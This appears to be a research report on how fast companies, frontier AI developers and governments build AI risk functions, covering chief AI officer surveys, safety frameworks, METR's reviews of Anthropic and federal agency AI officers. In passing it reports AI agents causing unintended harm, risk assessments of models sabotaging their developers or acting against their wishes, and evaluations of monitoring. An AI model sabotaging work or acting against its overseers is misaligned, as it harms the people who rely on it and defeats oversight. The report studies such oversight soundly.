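Results from other 2025 surveys differ by as much as those from IBM's two. In January and February 2025, the consultancy Access Partnership surveyed 3,739 senior IT decision-makers in nine countries for Amazon Web Services' *Generative AI Adoption Index* (2025). Sixty percent said their organization had appointed a chief AI officer, compared with 26% in IBM's survey from the same quarter.

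*The Chief AI Officer* (Sneider, 2026) lists several other counts. The share was 14% in a 2025 survey of 906 IT leaders by Foundry, which publishes *CIO* magazine. The firm pltfrm put it at 48% in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest listed companies. It was at most 0.6% for the exact title in The Official Board's organization charts.

Going from Foundry's 14% to AWS's 60% multiplies the odds by about nine, as does going from IBM's 26% to its 76%. A change of survey alone could therefore account for all of IBM's increase, even if no company had appointed anyone.

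Wording accounts for some of the disagreement. AWS's press release *Generative AI Adoption Index* describes the 60% as organizations with "a dedicated AI executive, such as Chief AI Officer", which would include a head of AI two levels below the chief executive. The choice of countries matters too. In India the share was 83%, according to AWS's *83% of Organisations in India Have Appointed Chief AI Officers* (2025). AWS surveyed roughly equal numbers in each country and didn't weight the results, so leaving out India would lower the overall share from 60% to about 57%.

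AWS and IBM both sell AI services, so they have an interest in telling companies that their competitors already have an executive in charge of buying such services. *Rewiring the C-suite* advises companies without a chief AI officer to "appoint one now". This commercial interest is a reason to look for a source with less at stake, though it doesn't prove that the figures are biased.

### Counting whoever leads AI

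The most useful comparison is a yearly survey of data and AI executives at Fortune 1000 companies and other large brands, which the industry adviser Randy Bean writes up. JD Supra's *The State of AI* reports that 38.5% of nearly 110 companies had a chief AI officer or equivalent in the 2026 edition, up from 33.1% a year earlier. If the share had grown at the rate IBM's figures imply, it would have reached 82%.

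The same survey suggests that IBM could have got 76% by counting data chiefs responsible for AI as well as chief AI officers. Nine in ten of the companies had a chief data officer, and 69.1% of respondents said that officer, or a combined data and AI office, was responsible for AI. The share of companies with either a chief AI officer or a data chief with the same duties was 81% if the 69.1% refers only to companies without a chief AI officer, and at least 69% if it refers to all the companies. IBM's 76% lies between these two figures.

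Asked whether the company has a chief AI officer, a chief executive may well say yes, thinking of the data chief who leads on AI. The data chief, answering Bean's more detailed questions, would distinguish the two jobs. This explanation fits the figures well, but nobody can confirm it without IBM's questionnaire. The 2025 study also counted "equivalents" and officers for a single region, so a looser definition probably isn't the only cause. Most likely, IBM switched to larger companies and to respondents with a broader idea of the job, while real adoption also rose by perhaps 10 to 20 points.

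### Who makes the decisions

Surveys also suggest that many of these officers have limited power. The consulting firm BCG (2026) asked 640 chief executives about their role in their company's AI decisions, and 72% said they were the main decision maker, twice the share of a year earlier.

This is compatible with IBM's figure, because a company can have a chief AI officer who prepares decisions for the chief executive. But if both figures held for the same companies, at least 48% of them would have both a chief AI officer and a chief executive who makes the main decisions, or nearly two-thirds of the companies with a chief AI officer.

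Futurum Group's *Futurum Survey Finds Organizations with a Chief AI Officer Are Nearly 3x* (2026) gives a more direct measure, based on responses from 820 AI decision-makers at large organizations. The chief AI officer was the main decision-maker at 29.4% of the organizations with the most advanced use of AI and at 11.5% of the rest. The average, weighted by group size, is about 14%. Futurum concludes that having a chief AI officer drives progress with AI, but a company that already relies heavily on AI also has more reason to create the post.

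### Measures that use the same method twice

Four other sources give some idea of change over time without switching from one kind of respondent to another, though none is very precise.

The share in Bean's survey rose from 33.1% to 38.5% in a year, which implies that adoption takes about 19 years to go from 10% to 90%. The survey covers only about 110 companies, so chance could produce an estimate anywhere from about 6 years to no growth. Even 6 years is three times as long as IBM's 2 years.

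The FTSE 100 count uses named people at a fixed list of companies, so it is more reliable than asking executives. According to Sneider's summary, 48% of the companies had a chief AI officer or equivalent in 2025, and 42% of the appointments dated from January 2024 or later. So about 28% of the companies would have had one before 2024. If pltfrm did its count in the middle of 2025, the 10-to-90 time is seven or eight years. The true time is longer if some of the recent appointees replaced an earlier officer.

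LinkedIn data that go back further show that the number of organizations with an AI leadership role more than tripled in five years, CIO Dive reported. If such organizations were still rare, tripling in five years implies a 10-to-90 time of about 20 years, and faster growth implies a somewhat shorter time. Most of those five years came before companies began using chatbots widely, so 20 years may be a fair estimate of the 10-to-90 time before the boom.

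Foundry's surveys may give the slowest estimate. The 11% reported in *CIO* magazine probably came from Foundry's own research, since Foundry publishes the magazine. If so, its share rose only from 11% in 2023 to 14% in 2025, which implies 32 years. However, Foundry may have changed its questions between the two surveys, and IT leaders may be slow to acknowledge an AI chief who takes over part of their job.

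| Source | Period | Implied 10-to-90 time |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's two surveys | 2025 to 2026 | 2 years |
| pltfrm's count of the FTSE 100 | 2024 to 2025 | 7 to 8 years |
| *CIO* magazine, then IBM | 2023 to 2025 | about 8 years |
| Bean's survey | 2025 to 2026 | about 19 years |
| LinkedIn | Five years to about 2024 | under 20 years |
| Foundry, if the 11% is its own | 2023 to 2025 | about 32 years |

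Companies' plans to appoint a chief AI officer are a poor substitute for figures on actual appointments. The NZ Herald quotes an earlier Foundry finding that 21% of companies planned to create the role. If another 11% already had one and every plan had been carried out, Foundry would have found 32% with the role in 2025 instead of 14%. In AWS's survey, another 26% of organizations planned to appoint a chief AI officer in 2026, and there is little reason to expect a larger share of them to follow through.

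### Promoting AI and managing its risks

Even an accurate count of chief AI officers would be weak evidence about risk functions, because most companies create the post to get more use out of AI. The officers in IBM's 2025 study said their companies had created the post mainly to set an AI strategy and speed up adoption. IBM's ranking of 11 of their responsibilities includes managing the AI budget and winning over other executives, but not ensuring that the company follows its rules on AI ethics and governance. Elsewhere, the report lists that task among the difficult ones that officers give low priority, and notes that companies may not consider it the officer's direct responsibility.

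IBM also measures the officers' success by the share of AI projects that produce business results. An officer judged that way has a reason to approve a doubtful project. In the same study, 68% of the officers said they start AI projects even when they can't assess the projects' effects. They meant effects on business value, but a company that can't measure what a system achieves will often have trouble measuring the harm it does.

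Some officers have a risk function. Fortune (2025) describes Gowtham Gundu, whom the shopping rewards app Fetch had hired less than two months earlier. His goals included AI governance for the whole company, but also partnerships and plans for bringing AI products to market. IBM says in an article that the job isn't meant to be "a compliance-only role". A job title alone doesn't show how much of an officer's time goes to managing risk.

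Counting chief AI officers can also miss companies that govern AI without one. Such a company may have a privacy lawyer who reviews every new AI system and can refuse to approve it. In a 2025 survey by the IAPP, the main association of privacy professionals, 77% of organizations were working on AI governance in some form, far more than had a chief AI officer in most counts. The true share is probably lower, because the IAPP's respondents are more likely than most people to work at organizations that take the subject seriously. But the gap suggests that companies often assign responsibility for AI governance without appointing a chief AI officer.

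### How far companies have got

No survey has followed the same companies through the five stages of building. The table combines figures from different groups of companies, so it shows only roughly how much companies have in place at each stage.

| Stage | Evidence | Why it may overstate progress |
|---|---|---|
| A person is named | 38.5% of about 110 large companies have a chief AI officer or equivalent | The officer may only promote AI |
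| A mandate is written | 88.7% of the same companies report safeguards and guardrails for AI | A guardrail can be one paragraph in a staff handbook |
| Staff and budget follow | Chief AI officers have an average team of five, and 61% control the AI budget | The team and the money are mostly for building and using AI |
| Authority to stop or escalate is granted | 57% of chief AI officers report to the chief executive or the board | A reporting line is not a right to halt anything |
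| The function is independently checked | At most 48% of organizations planned regular internal audits of AI agents | Plans, and the auditors may not be independent |

The 88.7% figure probably overstates how many companies have written mandates. *Survey Finds Corporate AI Adoption Moves From Experimentation to Deployment at Scale* (Werner, 2026) gives the same figure and adds that 79.4% of the companies call responsible AI a top priority. But in CNIL's survey of French organizations, only 19% of those using AI or planning to had a formal AI strategy or policy. Part of the difference is due to the many small organizations in the French survey. The rest is probably because the 88.7% comes from a question about guardrails, which nearly any company can say it has.

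The figure for audits comes from a survey of 894 organizations by the research firm IDC. *The Chief AI Officer* (Dayaratna, 2026), a publication sponsored by Microsoft, summarizes the results. In August 2025, IDC asked how organizations would keep the number of AI agents under control in the coming year. The choices included audits, standards for approving agents and hard limits on their number, and no more than 48% of organizations chose any one of them. IDC also found that 58% of organizations coordinated AI through a "center of excellence", a central team of specialists, and 22% through a business transformation office, while 13% had nobody coordinating it.

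In March 2026, IDC asked another 903 organizations what stood in the way of good AI governance. At least a fifth cited each of three obstacles: unclear ownership or a lack of leadership, a lack of expertise, and a lack of resources. One would expect these obstacles at companies that have named somebody but not yet moved on to the later stages.

IBM (2026) surveyed 2,000 technology executives in the same months as its survey of chief executives, and the results offer some evidence on authority. Two-thirds of the heads of IT and technology said they were accountable for AI systems they didn't fully control. Seventy percent of the executives said that teams across the business were deploying technology faster than IT could track, and 77% said that AI adoption was outpacing governance. If three-quarters of large organizations had really gained a working AI function within a year, fewer of their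 technology chiefs should be reporting these problems.

The same executives reported an average of 54 incidents in the past year in which an AI agent did something unintended or harmful and a person had to correct it. About nine of those took more than four hours to contain. According to IBM, organizations that build controls into their AI systems had 25% fewer incidents, although they may also be better run in other ways. The executives expected to have 38% more agents by 2027, so a team of five would need to grow to about seven to keep the same number of agents per person.

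### What boards disclose

Company filings show a faster rise than any of the surveys except IBM's. In EY's 2025 review of Fortune 100 companies, 48% mentioned AI when describing how the board oversees risk, up from 16% in 2024. That pace implies the share would rise from 10% to 90% in under three years.

This is better evidence of acceleration than the count of titles in two respects, because it concerns risk and comes from the same kind of document in both years. But the step it records is very small, since a company can add AI to the list of subjects its audit committee covers without hiring anyone or changing any decision. Some boards had presumably discussed AI for years before investors began to ask about it. New disclosure rules partly caused the earlier rise in companies reporting that their security chief briefs the board, and pressure from investors may be having a similar effect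 on what companies report about AI.

Filings also suggest that many companies don't yet have much for a chief AI officer to oversee. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* estimated that only 11% of companies had built AI deeply into their business in 2025.

### Why AI roles could really spread faster

The best argument that companies are adopting AI roles faster than before is that they no longer have to start from nothing. When Citicorp hired Steve Katz, few companies had anyone who could have done the job. A large company in 2026 usually has a security chief, a privacy or compliance officer and a data chief, who already know how to keep an inventory, assess a supplier and report to the board. It can quickly and easily assign AI to one of them. This already seems to be happening. In a survey by Deloitte (2026), 78% of chief data and analytics officers said AI had given them more power as decision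 makers, and many data protection officers in France help oversee AI projects.

Guidance also arrived early. NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, and an international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, followed that December. A new officer can copy a list of duties from these documents, and an auditor can check the company against them. But the first security chiefs had some help too. Britain published BS 7799, an early standard for managing information security, in 1995, the year Katz started, and companies still took decades to adopt the post.

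The adoption figures don't show whether existing staff who take on AI as an extra duty have the time or money for it. Like many of the French data protection officers, they may have little time and no budget. Reusing staff lets an organization complete the first stage faster, but it may take longer over the third. Deloitte found in another survey that 71% of organizations had at least five technology leaders among their top executives. With that many people involved, each can assume that another is watching the risks.

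A second argument is that AI has had chief executives' attention from the start, whereas security chiefs spent years trying to get it. In IBM's survey of technology executives, 80% reported that their chief executive had ordered a transformation based on AI. Such an order speeds up the appointment of people who promote AI, but it helps the risk function only if the chief executive is also willing to let someone slow a project down.

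### Comparing early years with early years

Comparing two or three years of growth in AI titles with the 30 years that security chiefs needed for the whole curve is misleading, because security chiefs also spread faster at first. The share of large American companies with a security chief probably passed 10% between 1997 and 2005 and was about 45% in 2010. Based on that stretch alone, the implied time for the rise from 10% to 90% is 11 to 29 years. The share of large financial institutions with a chief risk officer went from 10% between 1994 and 1998 to 65% in 2002, at least in Deloitte's sample, which implies 6 to 12 years for the same rise.

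By the better counts, chief AI officers are spreading faster than security chiefs did at the same stage, and about as fast as chief risk officers did in finance. They are spreading this fast across many industries, which chief risk officers never did. But rapid early growth can stop suddenly, as it did for security chiefs. In PwC's figures, the share of companies with one rose from 29% to 44% in one year and was only one point higher two years later.

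A reasonable central estimate of the 10-to-90 time for the title of chief AI officer in large companies is 10 years, with a range of 6 to 20. This assumes that nearly all large companies will eventually want the post. Many may instead leave AI with the chief data officer permanently, and the share with a separate AI officer could then level off at half or less.

The 10-year figure shouldn't be used for AI risk functions. Apart from the board disclosures, none of the evidence on mandates, staff, authority or audits was measured the same way at two points in time, so the speed of adoption can't be calculated. Until it can, the timelines for security chiefs and risk officers are a better starting point, perhaps shortened a little for companies that can use existing staff.

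A small study could settle whether companies are adopting the chief AI officer title faster than before. It could record which of 100 large companies have one, then check the same companies a year later, noting each time who is responsible for AI risk and how many people work on it. If 38.5% had a chief AI officer at the start, and adoption takes 10 years to rise from 10% to 90%, the share would be about 49% after a year. At IBM's rate, it would be 85%.

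## How far frontier AI developers have got

The companies that train the most capable AI models quickly published documents about managing risk, but those documents describe few of the people and teams needed to manage that risk. Of 20 companies that promised to publish a safety framework, 12 had done so by March 2025. None of the 12 frameworks sets up a central team to coordinate all of the company's work on AI risk.

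A frontier safety framework is a company policy that lists the dangerous abilities the company tests its models for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards a model needs if it has them. A framework is a written mandate, the second of the five stages of building a risk function.

### Twelve frameworks in eighteen months

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with a test version that December. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more joined later. The table treats all 20 as one group from the start.

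| Date | Companies with a framework | Share of the 20 |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 2 | 10% |
| Seoul summit, May 2024 | 3 | 15% |
| End of 2024 | 5 | 25% |
| March 2025, just after the deadline | 12 | 60% |
| Early 2026 | 12 | 60% |

The last count comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), which they later updated. They name six companies that broke the promise: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. They don't classify IBM and Samsung, which also signed, as having either kept or broken it. Leaving those two out would raise the share that kept the promise to 67%.

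From the end of 2023 to the end of 2024, the log-odds rose by 1.1. At that rate, the share would take about 4 years to go from 10% to 90%. Including the rush before the Paris summit cuts this to about 2 years, and also including the quiet year that followed raises it to between 3 and 4. Large financial institutions took about 20 years to appoint chief risk officers, but that is a much bigger step than publishing a policy.

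With only 20 companies, one document can change the result. If OpenAI had published its framework two weeks later, the share at the end of 2023 would have been 5%, and the 4-year figure would have been 2.4 years. The signatories also probably moved faster than the industry as a whole, since Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed nor published a framework.

The deadline had a clear effect. Of the 15 companies without a framework, 7 published one in the first three months of 2025, and none of the remaining 8 did in the following year. American cities responded to civil service requirements in much the same way.

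### Laws that require a framework

The promise made in Seoul was voluntary, but three sets of rules now cover some of the same companies.

| Rule | Applies from | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, through its code of practice | August 2025 | Give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a framework that also covers models used only inside the company |
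| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a similar framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours |

California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. Developers must publish a framework if their revenue is above $500 million a year, so even for the smallest, the maximum fine for a violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation.

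Punishing companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. In August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in much of its framework and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. California's governor signed SB 53 the next month, so the law can't have been the only reason for these changes, although the bill was already before the legislature.

The EU code is the most detailed on who does the work. It calls for developers to assign four jobs: overseeing the risk, owning it, monitoring how the company manages it, and checking that the arrangements work. The executive in charge of monitoring shouldn't also run research or product development. Banks keep the roles of security chief and head of IT separate for the same reason.

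Signing the code is optional. Meta declined, but the AI Act still applies to the company. Developers that sign can give the AI Office a framework without publishing all of it. Mistral signed, so more than 12 companies may have a framework by now.

### Who does the work

Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI compared the 12 frameworks with established practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. They scored each framework on 65 criteria, giving 0% for a criterion the text didn't mention, 25% for a partial description, 75% for a detailed one and 100% for an exemplary one.

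The median score was 18% overall and 20% for risk governance, which covers who makes decisions, who challenges them and who audits the result. Governance scores ranged from 7% at Cohere to 49% at Anthropic. These scores measure how fully the text describes an arrangement, not what share of the necessary functions a company has.

| Part of risk governance | Highest score | Companies scoring 0% |
|---|---|---|
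| Rules for deciding whether to develop or release a model | 75% (six companies) | 0 |
| Executive risk officer | 75% (Anthropic) | 8 |
| Internal audit | 50% (Microsoft) | 7 |
| Risk committee of managers | 90% (G42) | 9 |
| Central risk function | 50% (Nvidia) | 9 |

Nvidia's 50% is for risk management teams with the authority to intervene, but its framework doesn't spell out their roles.

Developers seem to have taken the stages out of order. Ten of the 12 scored at least 50% for their rules on developing and releasing models, but most don't describe an executive responsible for the risk. A rule requiring better safeguards for dangerous models is of limited use if nobody has the job of deciding whether the safeguards are good enough.

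Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the closest match to a chief risk officer. The officer approves decisions to train or release models and makes sure the policy gets enough resources. Employees can report violations to the officer anonymously, and reports about the officer's conduct can go to the board. But the framework doesn't make clear whether the officer belongs to the business side or to risk oversight, which matters because someone who approves a launch may find it hard to challenge it afterward.

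A company that copied the best governance provisions from all its peers would score 75%, which is 55 points above the median. In the other three areas of the evaluation, the gap is 22 to 33 points. Stelling and colleagues suggest that developers could borrow governance practices from older industries, whereas good ways to analyze AI risk may not exist yet. If they are right, most developers could improve their governance without waiting for new research.

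### What a score for text leaves out

A company may have functions that its framework doesn't mention. Google DeepMind's earlier framework named three internal councils that reviewed its decisions. The next version referred only to an "appropriate governance function", and the company's score fell, although the councils may have kept meeting. Amazon, Meta and Nvidia scored 0% for internal audit because their frameworks don't include checking AI risks among the internal auditors' duties, although companies of that size normally have an audit department.

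The scores could also be too high, because the evaluators took companies' commitments at face value. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a document describing its test results, although the company had promised in its framework to share them. Companies with weaker models can also promise more because they are less likely to have to act on their promises. G42, which scored 38% on governance, had help from SaferAI in writing its framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose.

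Evidence from 2026 is available but incomplete for the six companies that signed the White House accord in September. The scores in the table are from the evaluation, and the last column adds newer information.

| Company | Governance score | Arrangements in its framework | Developments in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | Responsible Scaling Officer; outside compliance review about once a year | Dropped its promise to pause unilaterally; had METR review its risk reports |
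| OpenAI | 35% | Safety advisory group; board committee with power to review decisions | Took part in METR's pilot |
| Nvidia | 23% | Risk teams and regular safety drills | Did not take part in the pilot |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 16% | Protection for whistleblowers | Did not take part in the pilot |
| Meta | 15% | A leadership team involved in risk decisions | Took part in the pilot; disclosed a testing incident |
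| Google DeepMind | 12% | Unnamed governance bodies | Took part in the pilot |

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the pilot, in which the evaluator assessed the risk that AI agents working inside the four companies would act against their developers' wishes. The pilot shows that these companies let an outsider look at their internal use of AI, but it gives little evidence about who inside them manages the risk.

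Anthropic's record is mixed. In February 2026 it removed its commitment to unilaterally stop training more capable models if its safeguards were inadequate, and published long explanations for the change. That weakened the fourth stage, authority to stop, because employees who wanted a pause could no longer point to a written promise. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers a review process before models go into internal use and changes to how the company reviews its risk reports.

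### Meeting the White House accord

The accord asks developers for several of the functions missing from their frameworks. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the other three. This is close to the Three Lines Model used in banks, with an outside auditor added.

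The document the companies signed on September 29, 2026 set no deadlines. They later agreed to a first deadline of December 31, 93 days after signing, for the internal teams and auditors. That is very little time to build a team, but a developer could meet the deadline by giving existing safety staff a new team name.

The accord creates no legal duty. President Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Five of the six companies, all but SpaceX, had already made voluntary commitments at the White House in 2023. Seven companies did so that July and eight more in September (White House, 2023). Those commitments included testing models before release, but two years later most frameworks described no risk officer or internal audit.

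The wording of the accord leaves room for very different levels of effort. The table applies the earlier checklist to it.

| Stage | Minimum that fits the accord | Convincing compliance |
|---|---|---|
| A person is named | An internal team exists by December 31 | The team has a named head who doesn't also run model development |
| A mandate is written | Minimum standards exist by January 31 | The standards cover models used internally and set limits that a model can fail |
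| Staff and budget follow | No amount specified | The company gives the team's headcount and computing budget, and both grow with its use of AI |
| Authority to stop or escalate is granted | The board committee receives reports | A serious unresolved problem blocks a launch until the committee decides |
| The function is independently checked | A signed contract with an auditor by December 31 | The auditor chooses what to test, reports to the committee, and later checks the repairs |

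The accord says that companies should fix the problems their teams and auditors find, but it sets no deadline and doesn't say whether a launch must wait for the fixes. A company could therefore comply with the wording and still release a model before finishing them.

If all six signatories met the accord's first deadline, at least half of the 12 developers in the evaluation would have an internal team to check AI controls. The six developers that signed and the six that didn't have the same median governance score, 19.5%. Microsoft and Amazon are among those that didn't sign.

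### An outside review of Anthropic

Outsiders were reviewing Anthropic's risk assessments before the accord, so its experience gives some idea of what the new auditors might achieve. In October 2025 the company published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which found a very low but not negligible risk that its models would sabotage the company's work or cause harm on their own. Two other employees and METR reviewed the report.

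A year later, METR examined part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

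Why a company is judged safe matters more to a forecaster than the judgment itself. If the company is safe mostly because its models aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, it could become unsafe with its next model even if its risk function doesn't change.

The review was limited as an independent check. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or removed any part of it, though it removed nothing. METR made minor changes after the company commented, but kept its conclusions.

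Anthropic has since given reviewers more access. On October 15, it announced that six METR staff would get nearly the same access to its systems as its own risk assessors, and that the company would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese-language article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). The announcement came five days before METR published its critical review, so it wasn't a response to the publication.

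The first results came in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic could no longer block METR's conclusions, but it could still remove confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers move faster.

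That may be a good reason, but it requires readers to trust METR's judgment. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that they shouldn't, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic's power to withdraw access is the biggest weakness in that comparison, because a bank can't remove its supervisors.

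The critical findings show that METR can disagree with Anthropic in public, but not what would happen if METR found something that should stop a launch. METR can't stop a launch itself, so the result would depend on whether somebody inside Anthropic had the authority to do it and was willing to use that authority.

OpenAI responded more concretely to METR's tests, reporting that it had closed a gap in its monitoring. A repair like this is better evidence of a working function than a company's agreement with the reviewer, because outsiders can later check whether the repair lasted.

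### Few companies and strong competition

A handful of companies can move faster than thousands because six chief executives or their deputies can meet together, a regulator can inspect every company, and each company can copy the others' policies. Frontier developers can also afford the staff, unlike a French village that needs a data protection officer. They acted quickly to meet the public deadline set by the Paris summit, though it required only a document.

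A small group is also fragile, because each company watches the others closely. Several frameworks allow a developer to relax its safeguards, or accept more risk, if competitors do less. Under Anthropic's earlier framework, quoted by Stelling and colleagues, the company might lower its required safeguards if a competitor had already reached the same dangerous capability without them. Google DeepMind added a similar provision in 2025.

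Suppose each of six companies has a 10% chance of weakening an important safeguard in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is 47%. If the others relax theirs in response, one company's decision becomes the industry's standard. A single company rarely has that much influence among thousands of companies in many industries.

Developers can defend these provisions by arguing that a company that stops alone may lose customers and researchers to a less careful rival without making anyone safer. A law or agreement that binds all the leading developers would weaken that argument, which is one reason to expect more from common deadlines than from each company's own promises.

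Commercial pressure can also strengthen a risk function. Investors and business customers may want to know who is responsible for preventing expensive failures, especially after the OpenAI breaches of 2026. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). If it lists on the New York Stock Exchange, the exchange's rules will require it to have an internal audit function. That function would deal largely with financial controls unless the board also told it to examine AI risks.

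Competition is likely to speed up the first two stages, since a new team and a written policy reassure customers at little cost. It hinders the fourth, because a delayed launch gives rivals time to catch up. A forecaster should therefore not use the 2 to 4 years for publishing a framework to estimate how long the authority to stop a model takes to develop. A list of the launches that each developer's risk staff tried to delay, and how many went ahead on schedule, would be useful evidence for that estimate.

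## How quickly governments build AI offices

Governments can name the head of a new AI office within two or three months of deciding to create it. Staff, money and a clear role take much longer. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the Pentagon chose an office in 2022 to oversee its responsible use of AI, and that the office had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026.

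Governments build AI offices for two tasks, which need separate estimates. The first is managing the risks of the AI that agencies such as tax authorities and armies use themselves, just as a bank manages the risks of its own systems. An agency can start by giving its head of IT an additional title. The second is testing or supervising AI that companies develop. Governments create public bodies to do this, and those bodies usually need specialists and sometimes new legal powers.

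### Chief AI officers in American agencies

In March 2024 the White House budget office issued a memo giving federal agencies 60 days to name a chief AI officer and 180 days to publish a plan for governing AI. The 24 major departments and agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act each had to set up a governance board as well. The Trump administration replaced the memo in April 2025 but kept all three requirements.

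*Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) compared the 2024 deadlines with public records up to October 20, 2024. The results for 2025 and 2026 come from the trade publication FedScoop.

| Requirement | Deadline | What agencies had done |
|---|---|---|
| Name a chief AI officer | May 27, 2024 | All 24 major agencies on time; 9 of 11 other large agencies by October 20 |
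| Set up a governance board | May 27, 2024 | All 24 referred to one in plans they published by October 20 |
| Publish a compliance plan | September 24, 2024 | 19 of the 24 on time, the other 5 within weeks; 6 of 11 other large agencies by October 20 |
| Publish a new compliance plan | September 30, 2025 | FedScoop found about 20, across 22 agencies |
| Publish an AI strategy | September 30, 2025 | FedScoop found 14, across the same agencies |
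| Add safeguards to high-impact uses, or stop them | April 3, 2026 | Mixed; five departments gave no public update |

The 24 major agencies acted much faster than the American cities that had to adopt civil service rules. Department heads answer to the president, and the White House was watching these deadlines closely. It had not watched as closely under a 2019 order on AI, when only 5 of 40 agencies published the required plans.

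Smaller agencies are harder to judge. Only 80 of the 266 agencies in the study had publicly named an officer, but many of the rest belong to a larger department and may rely on its officer. Among agencies that don't belong to a larger department, 76% had publicly named an officer.

Most agencies met the deadline by adding the title to an existing job. Of the 80 officers, 71 had another post, most often chief information officer. The Justice Department was the only agency to appoint someone from outside government, a computer science professor. Officers at large agencies told Wang and colleagues that a full-time post would have advantages, because questions from Congress, auditors and the press took up so much of their time. Some at small agencies thought there wasn't enough work for a full-time officer.

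About two-thirds of agencies requested nothing specifically for AI in their 2025 budgets. The others sought an average of $270,000 for their AI officer's staff and operations, roughly enough for one or two employees, except for the Defense Department, which proposed $435 million for its chief digital and AI officer. Of the 42 agencies that published full plans in 2024, 12 mentioned creating or expanding an AI team. Fourteen described safeguards for generative AI, and nine explained how those safeguards worked.

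### The deadline for high-impact uses

The April 2026 deadline for high-impact uses of AI is a better test of whether the officers changed anything. These are uses that can seriously affect people's rights or safety, such as software that helps doctors read breast scans. Agencies had to test these systems before use, assess and monitor their effects, train staff, and give people a way to appeal. They had to stop any use that didn't comply unless they got a waiver.

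FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what happened after the publication contacted 28 agencies.

| Agency | Position after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Reported on its safeguards for 90 uses; retired 4 others or moved them back to development |
| Labor | Reported full compliance for its one high-impact use |
| NASA | Said its one use had proper safeguards, but had not finished the independent review |
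| State | Retired one use; gave no information on appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Had not met all the requirements for its one use; decided another was not high-impact |
| Energy | Decided that its two uses, including a Microsoft Copilot assistant, were not high-impact |
| Commerce, Health, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | No public update |

The Department of Veterans Affairs offers the best evidence of authority to stop AI systems, since it took about 4% of its high-impact systems out of use. The Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency avoided the requirements for some systems by relabeling them. The new labels may have been correct, since an office assistant doesn't necessarily endanger anyone's rights, but nobody outside the agencies checked. The information about the agencies' safeguards also came from the agencies themselves.

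Homeland Security's silence matters more than most other agencies' because its agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people from photographs. The department had been operating under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. But agencies had known about similar requirements since March 2024, and their original deadline under the 2024 memo was December 1 of that year. The new administration gave them another 16 months, and several still weren't ready.

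### Chief information officers and security chiefs

American agencies have had to create similar roles twice before. A 1996 law required the major agencies to have a chief information officer (CIO), and a 2002 law required a senior official for information security, now usually called a chief information security officer (CISO). GAO, Congress's audit office, later checked whether agencies' policies gave these officials the roles the laws described.

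| Post | Law | GAO's report | Agencies that had fully defined the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISO | 2002 | *Federal Chief Information Security Officers*, 2016 | 11 of 24 |
| CIO | 1996 | *Federal Chief Information Officers*, 2018 | 0 of 24 |

If none of the 24 agencies had fully defined the CISO's role in 2002 and 11 had by 2016, the hazard rate was about 4% a year. At that rate, it would take 16 years for half of the agencies to fully define the role. This estimate is probably too slow, because GAO judged the agencies against a 2014 update of the law, although that update kept most of the earlier duties.

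The zero for CIOs also reflects a strict test. An agency failed if its policies left a gap in any of the six areas of responsibility GAO looked at, which included budgets, staffing and security. Many CIOs were doing much of the job. Still, although every one of these agencies had a CIO, none had written down all of the CIO's powers 22 years after the law. Most federal chief AI officers hold the new role alongside one of these older roles.

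### Testing institutes in Britain and the United States

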